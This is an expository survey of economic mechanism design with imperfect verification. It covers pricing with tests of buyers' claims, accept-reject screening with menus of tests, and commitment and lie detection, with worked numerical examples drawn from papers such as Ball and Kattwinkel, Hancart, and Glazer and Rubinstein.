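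Meir and colleagues respond with scoring rules, which make the final mark vary smoothly with the retest result. In one of their schemes, a student who reports x faces a retest with probability x. He gets x + 1/4 if the teacher doesn't retest him, and 2s − 3/4 if she does and he scores s. If his true average is t, he can expect

1/4 + 2tx − x²,

which is highest when he reports x = t. A slightly disappointing retest now costs him only slightly, and his final mark can never fall below −3/4. He also has no reason to do badly on purpose. The drawback is that marks are too generous on average, by as much as 1/4 for the weakest and strongest students.

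Meir and colleagues show that if the teacher could impose unlimited penalties, she could make retests as rare and this average error as small as she liked, even with noisy results. An honest student would still get the right mark on average, but he would get a disastrous one if she happened to retest him.

Another defense of large fines is that nobody pays them. Ferraioli and Ventre describe theirs as threats that never lead to a transfer of money. This is true in their model because honest agents never fail. Even then, the agent must believe that the principal would collect the fine and must have enough to lose. A household that can't raise a $30,000 deposit can't take part in the charity's scheme, although it may be the kind of household the charity wants to help.

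## Selling to a buyer whose claims can be tested

A seller who can rely only on a buyer's report earns the most by setting a single price. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, this price earns her half of the possible surplus. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate how much more she can earn with an imperfect test when her harshest penalty for failing it is refusing to sell to the buyer.

### The sale

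The buyer's valuation θ lies between a lowest value θL and a highest value θH, with density f(θ). If he gets quantity q and pays t, his utility is θq − t and the seller's profit is t − c(q), where c(q) is her cost. He reports a valuation θ' and takes the test for that report, which he passes with probability

α(θ'|θ) = exp(−|∫ λ(s) ds|), with s running from θ' to θ.

If the local precision λ is constant, a buyer with valuation θ who reports θ' passes the test with probability e^(−λ|θ' − θ|), so an honest buyer always passes. A buyer who understates his valuation by 0.1 passes 90% of the time when λ = 1 and 37% when λ = 10.

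The buyer can walk away without paying after he sees the test result, so the seller can't take deposits or fines. She excludes anyone who fails, so the buyer tells the truth if, for every θ',

θq(θ) − t(θ) ≥ α(θ'|θ)[θq(θ') − t(θ')].

No test directly measures what someone would pay. Ball and Kattwinkel have in mind a seller who checks which market segment a buyer belongs to, and they assume that everyone in a segment has the same valuation. They call this assumption stylized, and make it because problems in which buyers differ in two ways are much harder to solve. The same model describes a government that buys from a firm and can imperfectly check the firm's costs.

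### How a test reduces the buyer's rent

Let U(θ) be the surplus of an honest buyer. Without a test, the upper and lower limits on its slope meet at q(θ).

With a test, consider a buyer of type θ + h who claims to be θ, where h is small. He passes with probability of about 1 − λ(θ)h, and if he passes he gets U(θ) + hq(θ). Ignoring terms in h², he tells the truth only if

U(θ + h) ≥ U(θ) + h[q(θ) − λ(θ)U(θ)].

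The opposite lie gives an upper limit that is as far above q(θ) as the lower limit is below it, so the slope of U must satisfy

|U'(θ) − q(θ)| ≤ λ(θ)U(θ).

The two limits are no longer equal because α has a kink at the truth, so even a small lie carries a risk proportional to its size. A buyer who lies risks losing his surplus, so the test has more effect on buyers with more surplus.

The seller wants to leave buyers as little as possible, so she gives the lowest type nothing and lets U grow at the lower limit. This gives

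U(θ) = ∫ α(s|θ)q(s) ds, with s running from θL to θ,

and Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no incentive compatible mechanism with the same quantities can leave type θ less. Without a test, the formula is the same except that α is replaced by 1. Selling one more unit to type s then adds the same amount to the surplus of every higher type. With a test, it adds less to the surplus of types further away.

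Ball and Kattwinkel point out that the formula comes only from small lies, although it looks as if type θ were tempted to claim to be s directly. Each type's surplus depends on what he could get by posing as the type just below him, and the risk of detection reduces the surplus a little at each step.

### The new virtual value

The seller's profit is the value that trade creates, minus her costs and the buyers' surplus. Substituting the formula for U and changing the order of integration gives

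∫ [φ(θ)q(θ) − c(q(θ))] f(θ) dθ, with θ running from θL to θH,

where the virtual value is

φ(θ) = θ − (1/f(θ)) ∫ α(θ|ξ)f(ξ) dξ, with ξ running from θ to θH.

The first term is what type θ would pay for another unit. The second is the extra rent that higher types ξ get when the seller sells that unit to θ. Setting α to 1 gives Myerson's virtual value. As λ rises from zero towards infinity, φ(θ) rises from Myerson's virtual value towards θ.

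In a draft of the paper, Ball and Kattwinkel work out φ for two common distributions with constant λ. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1,

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − e^(−λ(1 − θ)))/λ.

For a buyer with θ = 0.45, the virtual value is −0.1 without a test and about 0.03 with a test of λ = 1. Serving him would lose the seller money overall without the test but gains her a little with it. If valuations are exponentially distributed with mean 1/γ, the virtual value is θ − 1/(γ + λ). When the mean is 1, a test with λ = 1 lowers the valuation at which the virtual value reaches zero from 1 to 1/2.

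### From one price to a price schedule

Suppose the seller has a single item that costs her c to supply, and φ is increasing. Now q is the probability that the buyer gets the item. Each type adds (φ(θ) − c)q(θ) to her profit, so she should always sell to him if φ(θ) exceeds c and never if it is lower. Lotteries don't help her. The cutoff θ* is the valuation at which φ(θ*) = c, and buyers above it pay

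t(θ) = θ* + ∫ (1 − α(s|θ)) ds, with s running from θ* to θ.

If the test is useless, the integral is zero and everyone pays θ*. With a useful test, a buyer who falsely claims to qualify for a lower price might lose the item, so the seller can charge him more when he reports truthfully.

The price rises at the rate λ(θ)U(θ). It rises slowly just above the cutoff, where buyers have little surplus to lose by failing the test, and faster as their surplus grows.

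So far, the derivation has ruled out only small lies. To see that large ones don't pay either, suppose type θ claims to be a lower type θ' who gets the item. With an exponential authentication rate, his honest surplus can be split into two parts:

U(θ) = α(θ'|θ)U(θ') + ∫ α(s|θ) ds, with s running from θ' to θ.

Lying would give him

α(θ'|θ)U(θ') + α(θ'|θ)(θ − θ').

The first terms are the same. The second term is larger if the buyer is honest, because every s between θ' and θ is closer to θ than θ' is, so α(s|θ) is larger than α(θ'|θ). He also gains nothing by exaggerating his valuation, since he would pay more and might fail the test.

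### A worked example

Suppose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the item costs nothing to supply, and λ is constant. If the seller knew every valuation, she would earn 0.5 on average.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, which is also the lowest price | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| Highest price | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.900 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.415 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
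| Value lost because some buyers go without | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.005 |

When λ = 1, a buyer above the cutoff pays

t(θ) = θ − 1 + exp(−(θ − 0.433)).

A buyer who values the item at 0.9 pays 0.527 and keeps a surplus of 0.373. If he claimed the cutoff value, he would pay only 0.433, but he would pass the test just 63% of the time, so his expected surplus would be 0.63 × 0.467, or about 0.29. If he claimed 0.8, he would pass 90% of the time and pay 0.493, for an expected surplus of about 0.369, slightly less than he gets by telling the truth.

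The weaker test raises revenue by only 9%, even though it would catch the highest type 43% of the time if he claimed to be at the cutoff. The gain is small because the test rarely catches small lies and a buyer who fails loses only his surplus. With a deposit of 1, the seller would earn the full 0.5 using the same test.

Most of the 9% gain comes from charging higher types more. If the seller kept the cutoff at 0.5 and used the best rising schedule above it, she would earn 0.268. Lowering the cutoff to 0.433 adds the remaining 0.004. When λ = 10, lowering the cutoff matters almost as much as charging higher types more.

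These figures assume that honest buyers never fail the check. Suppose instead that it wrongly rejects a fixed share of them and lowers liars' chances of passing in the same proportion. The same prices still keep buyers honest, but the seller loses the sales to those she rejects. With λ = 1, a wrongful rejection rate of just over 8% would leave her worse off than charging everyone 0.5 without checking. With λ = 10, the rate would have to be about 40%.

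### Who gains from better tests

In a 2019 draft, Ball and Kattwinkel say that more accurate verification makes the allocation more efficient and gives the seller a larger share of the surplus. In the example, her share of the value that trade creates rises from 66.7% to 67.0% when λ = 1, and to 84% when λ = 10.

Buyers can still gain, because there is more surplus to share. The test with λ = 1 benefits everyone with a valuation between 0.433 and 0.823, compared with a single price of 0.5. Those with valuations below 0.5 would not have bought at that price, and the rest now pay less. Only buyers above 0.823, about 18% of the total, pay more.

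As the test improves, the buyers' average surplus rises from 0.125 to a peak of about 0.139 when λ is a little over 2. It then falls, dropping below 0.125 once λ exceeds about 4.6. No buyer's surplus can exceed 1/λ, so when λ = 10 the highest type gets only 0.1, compared with 0.5 without a test. But at that λ, buyers with valuations between 0.1 and 0.6 are still better off than under the single price.

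### Choosing quantities

The seller may be able to offer different quantities or qualities, such as several sizes of a data plan. Assume that her marginal cost c' starts at zero, rises with quantity, and eventually exceeds the highest valuation. If φ is increasing, her best mechanism is

c'(q(θ)) = max{φ(θ), 0}

t(θ) = θq(θ) − ∫ α(s|θ)q(s) ds, with s running from θL to θ.

Each buyer gets the quantity that would be efficient if his valuation were φ(θ). For example, if supplying q costs q²/2 and valuations are again uniform between 0 and 1, the quantities for three types are:

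| Valuation | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Efficient quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The highest type always gets the efficient quantity, since there is no higher type who could gain by posing as him. The seller gives everyone else less than the efficient quantity so that higher types gain less by posing as them. With a better test, she doesn't have to cut these quantities as much. Her average profit is 0.083 without a test, 0.089 when λ = 1, and 0.130 when λ = 10. If she knew every valuation, it would be 0.167.

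The argument against large lies also works here, because higher types get larger quantities.

### Other kinds of test

Ball and Kattwinkel extend these results to most-discerning authentication rates that aren't exponential, provided honest buyers always pass and the rates are smooth enough to have a well-defined local precision. The formula for φ then uses exp(−∫ λ(s) ds) in place of α. Since this term depends only on how well the test catches small lies, two tests with the same local precision lead to the same prices, even if one is much worse at catching large lies.

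This works only if large lies stay unattractive. Suppose the test in the example has λ = 1, but its chance of catching a lie is capped at 30%. The highest type could claim to be at the cutoff and have a 70% chance of saving money. His expected surplus would be 0.7 × 0.567, or about 0.40. He gets 0.43 by telling the truth, so the same prices are still optimal. But if the cap were 20%, lying would give him 0.45, and the seller would have to change her prices. Ball and Kattwinkel give a general condition on how often large lies can succeed, which is looser when quantities rise quickly with the buyer's type.

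The theatre's card checker doesn't fit these formulas, because it catches even the smallest lie 90% of the time. The most tempting lie is therefore the one that gets the lowest price, however far it is from the truth. With uniform valuations, a seller using this checker could set a lowest price of 0.091 and charge buyers with valuations θ above that 0.009 + 0.9θ. A buyer with θ = 0.8 would pay 0.729 and keep 0.071, the same as he would get on average by claiming the lowest price. The seller would earn about 0.455, more than she does with the exponential test when λ = 10.

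### Auctions

With several bidders, the seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that value exceeds her cost. She tests the bidders at the same time, so one bidder's result can't affect which test another takes.

If the bidders are alike, the one with the highest valuation wins, provided that he is above the reserve price. In an ordinary second-price auction, he would pay whichever is higher, the reserve price or the second-highest bid. Call this amount r. In the draft with the full auction result, Ball and Kattwinkel show that the seller can charge him

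r + ∫ (1 − α(s|θ)) ds, with s running from r to θ.

Suppose there are two bidders with valuations of 0.9 and 0.6, both drawn from the uniform distribution, and λ = 1. The winner pays 0.641 instead of 0.6. A bidder who understates his valuation to save money now risks failing the test and losing the item.

If the bidders differ, the auction favours those whose valuations tend to be lower, as Myerson's does. It also favours those whom the seller can check more precisely, because selling to them gives away less rent. Suppose both bidders' valuations are uniform, but λ is 10 for the first bidder and 0 for the second. A first bidder with a valuation of 0.7 has a virtual value of about 0.605, so he beats a second bidder with a valuation of 0.8, whose virtual value is 0.6.

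### When a buyer can hide his student card

Lotteries can become useful again when the evidence is deterministic and buyers can hide it. *Price discrimination through communication* (Sher and Vohra, 2015) gives the example of a bookseller. Students who need a book for a class value it at 3, other students value it at 1, and nonstudents value it at 2. More than half of the students need it. Only students have a student card, and nobody can prove that he isn't a student.

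The bookseller would like to charge students 3 and nonstudents 2, but students would then hide their cards to pay the lower price. The bookseller can therefore use the cards only to offer students a discount.

Suppose there are 70 nonstudents, 20 students who need the book, and 10 who don't. Charging everyone 2 earns 180. A student price of 1 would bring in the 10 students who don't need the book, but the 20 who do would also pay 1 instead of 2, and revenue would fall to 170.

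The bookseller does better if she charges 2 for the book and also lets anyone with a student card pay 0.5 for a 50% chance of getting it. Students who don't need the book are willing to buy this lottery. Those who need it value the lottery at 1.5, which would give them a surplus of 1, the same as buying the book for 2. They are still willing to buy the book, so revenue rises to 185.

The lottery costs the bookseller nothing because students who need the book can already get a surplus of 1 by posing as nonstudents. She can therefore offer other students a deal that would be worth up to 1 to the students who need the book, without giving those who need it any more rent. In Ball and Kattwinkel's pricing model, by contrast, selling more to a lower type always raises the rents of the types above him.

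The bookseller may even give the book more often to people who value it less. If a few students value it at 2.1, they will prefer the lottery, which gives them a surplus of 0.55 instead of 0.1. They then get the book half the time, while nonstudents who value it at 2 always get it.

Sher and Vohra show that the seller doesn't need lotteries if the evidence is hierarchical, meaning that whenever a buyer can pose as two types with lower valuations than his own, the higher of those two can also pose as the lower. The bookseller's evidence isn't hierarchical, because a student who needs the book can pose as a nonstudent or as a student who doesn't need it, but a nonstudent can't pose as a student. They also identify the evidence structures that make lotteries unnecessary for any valuations and any distribution of types. These structures are very close to the case where the seller can tell the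 market segments apart.

The lottery could take the form of a lower-quality version of the product, a delay, or a risk that negotiations break down. Sher and Vohra describe a form of bargaining in which the buyer gradually admits to a higher valuation and to having more evidence. At each stage, the seller either presses him further, at the risk that he walks away, or asks for his evidence and makes a final offer. This bargaining can achieve the same result as the best mechanism, and the seller only has to commit to her final offer.

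### When the test doesn't reveal the valuation

*Revenue Maximization with Partially Verifiable Information* (Reuter, 2023) drops the assumption that the seller can check valuations. Reuter considers it very hard to verify that someone would pay exactly $100 for an item. In his model, each bidder has a valuation that nobody can check and a characteristic that the bidder can partly prove, such as an address in an art auction. The characteristic doesn't affect how much the bidder wants the item, but the seller can use it to infer which valuations are more likely.

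Suppose half of a seller's customers are students with valuations uniform between 0 and 1, and the other half have valuations uniform between 0 and 2. If only students can prove that they are students, the seller can charge them 0.5 and everyone else 1, and earn 0.375 per customer. If anyone can pass as a student, her best single price is 2/3, which earns 0.333. Even a perfect check of student status leaves buyers with most of their rent. For example, a student who values the item at 0.9 still pays only 0.5.

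Reuter's seller often has to treat bidders with different characteristics as one group. Suppose bidders live in poor, middling or rich neighbourhoods. Those from middling neighbourhoods can produce evidence of a poor address, and those from rich ones can produce evidence of a middling address but not a poor one. The seller would like to favour poorer bidders, whose virtual values are higher at any given valuation. She can't separate the poor from the middling, so she puts them in one group and the rich in another. To keep the rich out of the first group, she asks all its members, including those from middling neighbourhoods, for evidence of a poor address. She then compares bidders by their group's average virtual value.

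This method works only if the characteristics can be ranked by how high buyers' valuations tend to be, meaning that a higher-ranked characteristic has a lower virtual value at every valuation. The bookseller's customers can't be ranked this way because some students value the book more than nonstudents do and others value it less.

The seller can have bidders fill in a questionnaire before the auction and then set the rules based on their answers. She doesn't have to commit to the rules in advance, because the best rules given the answers are the same ones she would have committed to.

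Reuter also finds that bidders gain nothing from a right to remain anonymous. Bidders from poor neighbourhoods want to reveal their addresses because the seller will favour them. The seller then infers that anyone who stays silent is probably richer, so bidders from middle-income neighbourhoods want to reveal theirs too. This continues until only bidders with the least favourable characteristic have no reason to reveal it, and the seller can identify them by their silence.

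Reuter's checks never err. Ball and Kattwinkel's tests are noisy, but they reveal the valuation when the buyer is honest. If a seller checks student cards through an imperfect identity service, her checks can err and don't reveal even an honest buyer's valuation. Neither paper works out the best prices for her.

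## Accepting or rejecting an applicant without money

An employer filling a job at a fixed salary can only accept or reject each applicant, and every applicant wants to be accepted. She can't sort them by charging different prices, as a seller can with buyers. If she relies only on their reports, she has to hire every type with the same probability, so she can favour able applicants only by testing them.

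### How much one test buys

Take the earlier test, which able applicants pass with probability 0.9 and unable ones with probability 0.3. Suppose the employer hires a share w1 of those who pass and w0 of those who fail. Able applicants get the job with probability p = 0.9w1 + 0.1w0, and unable ones with probability r = 0.3w1 + 0.7w0. Eliminating w1 gives

r = p/3 + (2/3)w0.

For any given p, she minimizes r by hiring as few applicants who fail the test as she can. If p is at most 0.9, she can reject everyone who fails, and r = p/3. She can't make r any lower, because unable applicants can always claim to be able and take the test.

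To raise p above 0.9, she has to hire everyone who passes and some of those who fail. Then w0 = 10(p − 0.9), and

r = 7p − 6.

| Able applicants hired | Unable hired, reports alone | Unable hired, with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Until the able applicants' chance of acceptance reaches 0.9, raising it by three percentage points raises the unable applicants' chance by one. Above 0.9, each additional percentage point for the able raises the unable applicants' chance by seven.

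Suppose half of applicants are able, and the employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one. If she relies on reports alone, she earns nothing, since p and r are then equal. If she hires everyone who passes the test, she earns 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 per applicant.

With these payoffs, the employer should hire only those who pass the test if between 25% and 87.5% of applicants are able. Below that range she should hire nobody, and above it she should hire everybody. The test helps her most when half of applicants are able. It would add 0.18 to her payoff if 40% were able, and 0.22 if 60% were. If a bad hire lowered her payoff by 4 instead of 1, she should reject even those who pass unless more than 57% of applicants were able.

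### Letting applicants choose their test

An employer with several tests can learn something about each applicant by letting them choose which one to take. In *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests*, Hancart (2022) works out the best menu for an employer who decides whom to accept only after seeing each applicant's choice and result.

In one example, a university can make a standardised test such as the SAT compulsory or optional. Some of the students it wants do badly on the test. Suppose the student population is as follows:

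| Student | Share | Gets a high grade | Gets in if test is compulsory | Gets in if test is optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, good at tests | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suitable, bad at tests | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Unsuitable | 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the test is compulsory, the university admits students with high grades and rejects the rest, most of whom are unsuitable. With stakes of 1 and −1, it earns about 0.233 per applicant.

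If the test is optional, all the suitable students who are bad at tests opt out, and so do half of the unsuitable ones. The two groups are equally large, so the university is indifferent about admitting students who opt out. It admits two-thirds of them, which gives unsuitable students the same chance of admission whether or not they take the test. The university's payoff rises to about 0.267. Some unsuitable students have to opt out, because if none did, the university would admit everyone who opted out, and the unsuitable students would want to opt out too.

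Hancart assumes that students can't lower their grades on purpose. If students also stated their type, the university could do even better. It could make those who said they were bad at tests take the test anyway, and admit everyone with a low grade and half of those with a high one. Suitable students who are bad at tests would get in with probability 3/4, and unsuitable students who imitated them would still get in with probability 2/3. But if students could fail on purpose, they would all claim to be bad at tests and then fail. Failing on purpose wouldn't help them under the optional test, which would then be the best the university could do for suitable students who are bad at tests without admitting more unsuitable ones.

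To find the best menu in general, Hancart uses an artificial game. Let P(t, θ) be the chance that type θ gets in if he takes test t, given the principal's rule for accepting people. Each suitable type θ picks a test s(θ). Each unsuitable type θ' picks a suitable type m(θ') to imitate, and takes that type's test. If f(θ) is the share of type θ, the principal's payoff is

Σ f(θ)P(s(θ), θ) − Σ f(θ')P(s(m(θ')), θ'),

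where the first sum runs over suitable types and the second over unsuitable ones. The principal and the suitable types try to make this as large as possible, and the unsuitable types, who can randomize, try to make it as small as possible. The tests that suitable types pick in equilibrium form the best menu.

In this game, a suitable type chooses a test to serve the principal, but he would make the same choice for himself. His imitators already take the test that gives them their best chance of being accepted, so they would be accepted no more often if they followed him to another test on the menu. A move that raised his own chance would therefore help the principal. Since he has already made the best choice for her, no move can raise his chance.

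Each suitable type needs only one test, so the best menu never has to contain more tests than there are suitable types.

### When one test is enough

If one of the available tests is more informative than all the others in Blackwell's sense, some optimal menu includes it. Whether the principal should also offer other tests depends on which types she wants to accept. If the most informative test is pass-fail, she needs no other test when the types she wants are adjacent in a ranking by probability of passing. These could be the types most likely to pass, the least likely, or a group in the middle.

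In the university example, an unsuitable type lies between two suitable ones. Whenever types are ordered this way, there is some mix of applicants for which the principal gains by adding a less informative test, even a completely uninformative one. If she wants to accept both the best and the worst performers, Hancart finds that at least one optimal menu always includes a less informative test, though that test doesn't help her if she would accept everyone anyway.

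A single test is also enough if the principal can vary only how hard it is and wants to accept everyone above some level of ability. To get applicants to use both a hard test and an easy one, she would have to accept some who failed the hard test and reject some who passed the easy one. She would do better to pick one test and follow its result.

Offering a choice of tests is more useful when ability has several dimensions. Suppose a firm can test either technical or managerial skill. If it would hire anyone who is excellent at one, however bad they are at the other, it should let applicants choose their test, whatever the mix of applicants. If it needs both skills in the same person, it should offer only one test for some mixes of applicants.

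More generally, a test belongs in some best menu if it is the best available test for telling one suitable type from all the unsuitable ones, however well or badly it separates the suitable types from each other. Ball and Kattwinkel's ranking covers every other type because it has to work for any goal, whereas Hancart's principal already knows which types she wants to reject.

A true-false question is also a menu of two tests. *Screening Knowledge* (Dasgupta, 2023) studies an examiner who passes or fails a candidate based on the candidate's knowledge of one statement. The candidate's type is the probability p that he gives to the statement being true, so he expects to be right with probability p if he answers "true" and 1 − p if he answers "false".

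If the examiner passes everyone who is right, the candidate answers "true" whenever his probability p that the statement is true is above 1/2. Suppose she wants him to answer "true" only if he is at least two-thirds sure, perhaps because the statement sounds obvious. She can pass everyone who correctly answers "false" but only half of those who correctly answer "true", though this means failing some candidates who are right. His chance of passing is then p/2 if he answers "true" and 1 − p if he answers "false", so he answers "true" when p is at least 2/3.

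Dasgupta proves that the examiner never needs anything more complex than a true-false question, possibly with unequal rewards or a third option of "unsure". Rewarding "unsure" can make sense if good and bad candidates are about equally likely to have learned nothing, since the examiner then learns little about a candidate's quality from an admission of ignorance. If the examiner can also choose the subject, an ordinary true-false question is always best.

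### Failing an early task on purpose

Interviewers often choose the next question after hearing the last answer. Deb and Stewart point out that an applicant may then pretend not to know something in order to avoid a harder follow-up.

Suppose an interviewer asks a hard second question after a right answer and an easy one after a wrong answer, and hires anyone who gets the second question right. Able applicants answer the hard question correctly with probability 0.6 and the easy one with probability 0.9. For unable applicants, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. Everyone will therefore get the first question wrong on purpose, since the easy question gives them a better chance of being hired.

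The interviewer could remove the temptation for able applicants by also hiring three-quarters of those who get the hard question wrong. An able applicant would then have a 0.9 chance of being hired after either answer to the first question. But an unable applicant who got the first question right would have a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775.

Under group monotonicity, no unsuitable type is better at any task than a suitable one, so the employer can avoid this problem by repeating the most informative task and counting successes. Deb and Stewart prove this by taking any sequence that includes other tasks and replacing those tasks one by one. Each time, the employer sets the most informative task instead and uses its result, with some added randomness, to decide how the test continues. Workers may respond by changing when they make an effort, but group monotonicity ensures that any such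 change helps the employer. Letting workers choose from a menu of tests gives her no further benefit in this case.

If no task is more informative than the rest, the employer could use the sequence that would be best if everyone always tried. With two types and group monotonicity, that sequence is still optimal. With more types, a sequence in which some workers fail on purpose is sometimes better. Workers may also fail on purpose if the available tasks change over time, even if the employer always sets the most informative one.

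### Testing two qualities

A principal who requires two qualities can test them together or one after the other. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares these procedures for agents who can change how they appear through effort. The tests involve no chance, so anyone who makes enough effort passes. The effort needed depends on how far the qualities he must show are from his true ones. The principal wants to accept as many qualified agents as possible without accepting any unqualified ones.

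A regulator might require banks to have enough liquid assets and a sound leverage ratio. If she checks liquidity first, a bank can buy liquid assets to pass, then sell them to improve its leverage ratio before the second check. If she checks both together, the bank has to meet both standards at the same time, which costs more.

Qiu and Shan show that an easier procedure can be better than a harder one if agents only fake their qualities. Suppose every agent gains 1 from acceptance and loses 1 for each unit of distance he fakes. The principal can set each pass mark one unit beyond what she requires. Anyone who falls short of either requirement would then lose more than 1 by faking that test alone, so he stays out under any procedure. But many qualified agents also fall short of these inflated marks and have to exaggerate to pass. An easier procedure lets more of them in, so the best choice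 is strict tests in a fixed order.

If agents really improve, the principal no longer needs to inflate her standards, since someone who meets them deserves to pass. But if she tests two standards in a fixed order, an agent can meet the first, abandon it, and then meet the second. If she tests both at once, he has to meet both together, so she accepts exactly those who have become qualified. Testing in a random order can work as well under mild conditions, because an agent who doesn't know which test comes first may choose to prepare for both.

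### Checking half of a claim

Sometimes the principal can check one part of a claim perfectly but doesn't have time to check the rest. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs. The worker describes both jobs, but the employer has time to call only one of his former employers.

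They derive a limit on how well she can do, which they call the L-principle. If one worker did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second, then under any rule the probabilities that she makes the wrong decision about each of them add up to at least 1.

To see why, suppose the best worker makes the claim that gives him the best chance. If she rejects him, she is wrong about him. If she accepts him after checking only his first job, the worker who did well only in that job could have made the same claim and got in. If she checks only his second job, the third worker could have done the same. So she is wrong about at least one of the three whatever she does.

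The best rule minimizes the total probability of a mistake subject to one such inequality for every set of three types with this structure. A computer can solve this linear programming problem quickly. When there are two aspects to check and finitely many types, the employer never needs more randomness than a fair coin.

A judge may need to flip a coin, though. Suppose she wants to release a suspect if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. Each witness has told one of three stories, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The suspect's lawyer knows both stories. If the judge investigates one witness, she learns that witness's story, but this alone doesn't change the probability that the other story is different.

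The judge can ask the lawyer for both stories, toss a coin to decide which witness to investigate, and release the suspect if that part of the lawyer's claim is true. A lawyer whose witnesses disagree tells the truth and always succeeds. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches him half the time. The witnesses agree with probability 1/3, so the judge makes a mistake with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Without a coin, her best rule is to release the suspect if the lawyer can point to a witness who told the second or third story. This rule wrongly releases the suspect when both witnesses told the second story or both told the third, which happens with probability 2/9.

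In other cases, the employer doesn't need to flip a coin. Suppose each of two scores is uniform between 0 and 1, and she wants to hire if they add up to at least 1. If she checks the first score and hires when it is at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead lets the applicant choose which score to show and hires when it is at least 2/3, she is wrong a sixth of the time, and no rule does better. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that such thresholds are optimal for uniform scores if higher scores are always better and the unsuitable types form a convex set.

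This no longer holds with three aspects. Suppose a worker has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants to hire him if at least two went well. The employer does best by asking him to name two good jobs and tossing a coin to decide which to check. Workers with only one good job are then hired half the time, so she makes a mistake with probability 3/16, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without a coin.

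With two aspects, the right rule leads to a mistake at most a third of the time. If a share δ of types are suitable, rejecting everyone is a mistake with probability δ. Checking one aspect at random leads to a mistake with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because every unsuitable type has to lie about at least one aspect. The smaller of these two probabilities is at most 1/3.

### Whether the principal has to commit

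In the truthful version of the three-type hiring example, the employer had to reject some applicants she knew to be suitable. She avoided this by letting applicants choose their own tests. In many accept-reject problems, the principal can do just as well without the power to commit.

For example, suppose that lawyers whose witnesses agree choose at random among the half-true claims. When the judge hears that one witness told the first story and the other told the second, there is a two-thirds chance that the claim is true, a one-sixth chance that both told the first story, and a one-sixth chance that both told the second. She therefore wants to investigate one witness and release the suspect if what she finds matches the claim. She is indifferent about which witness to investigate, so she is willing to toss a coin.

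Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this works for every finite problem with two aspects. They don't consider it essential, since a listener might keep to her rules to protect her reputation. It also depends on the judge tossing a fair coin even though she has no reason to prefer fair odds to any others.

*Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) lists several papers with similar results, including Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019). These results concern agents who can prove things about themselves and want the same decision whatever their type, and a principal who faces a fixed distribution of types.

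Hancart extends the result to tests that can give wrong results. In the artificial game, the principal gets the same payoff whether she moves before or after the unsuitable types, so she gains nothing by announcing her rule in advance. Deb and Stewart also find that their main result on repeating the most informative task holds without commitment.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a more general condition for principal-agent problems. Commitment has no value if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's payoff changes continuously with her rules. Accept-reject problems meet the continuity requirement because an applicant who is indifferent between two tests has the same chance of getting in with either. If a tiny change in the rules makes him switch tests, the employer's payoff barely changes. A seller's payoff, however, can jump because raising a price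 by one cent can lose her a sale.

Preusser mentions a 2020 paper by Silva in which imperfect evidence makes commitment valuable, so Hancart's result for accept-reject problems doesn't apply to every problem with imperfect tests. Preusser's own exception arises when the agent can influence his type. Suppose a regional government wants funding for a project that costs 0.5. The project's value will lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.4, and the region can choose how risky to make it. The region can prove the final value to the funding agency.

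If the agency can't commit, it will approve any project worth at least 0.5. The region then arranges for a value of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the agency gains nothing. If the agency commits to approving only projects worth at least 0.8, the region aims for 0.8 and succeeds half the time. The agency gains 0.3 from each success, or 0.15 on average. For this commitment to hold, the agency has to be willing to turn down a project worth 0.7. If risk itself makes the region worse off, the agency may also have to promise to approve some bad projects, or the region won't try.

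### When the listener detects only some lies

A principal who can't commit may also have to rely on chance to expose lies. Suppose a worker's ability is uniform between 0 and 1, and he wants his employer to think it is as high as possible. She detects half of all false claims and never mistakes a true one for a lie. She can't promise to punish liars, so she simply makes her best estimate of ability from what she hears. The following behaviour is an equilibrium:

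| True ability | What the worker claims | Employer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A false ability above 0.6 | 0.2 if she detects the lie, 0.6 if not |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | The truth | His true ability |
| Above 0.6 | The truth | 0.6 |

A liar can expect an estimate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so only workers with abilities below 0.4 want to lie. They spread their claims so that the employer's best estimate is 0.6 after any claim above 0.6 that she doesn't know to be false. She believes workers who claim abilities between 0.4 and 0.6 because nobody imitates them. Workers with abilities above 0.6 also tell the truth, but she underestimates them because liars make the same claims. If she could never detect a lie, she would ignore what workers said and estimate 0.5 for everyone.

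Dziuda and Salas (2018) study a game of this kind, in which the speaker and the listener have no common interest. Min and Ederer (2025) write in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* that such games have many equilibria, and that Dziuda and Salas select one informative equilibrium by making two assumptions about how the listener interprets unexpected messages. Min and Ederer also note that the speaker never reveals everything in that model.

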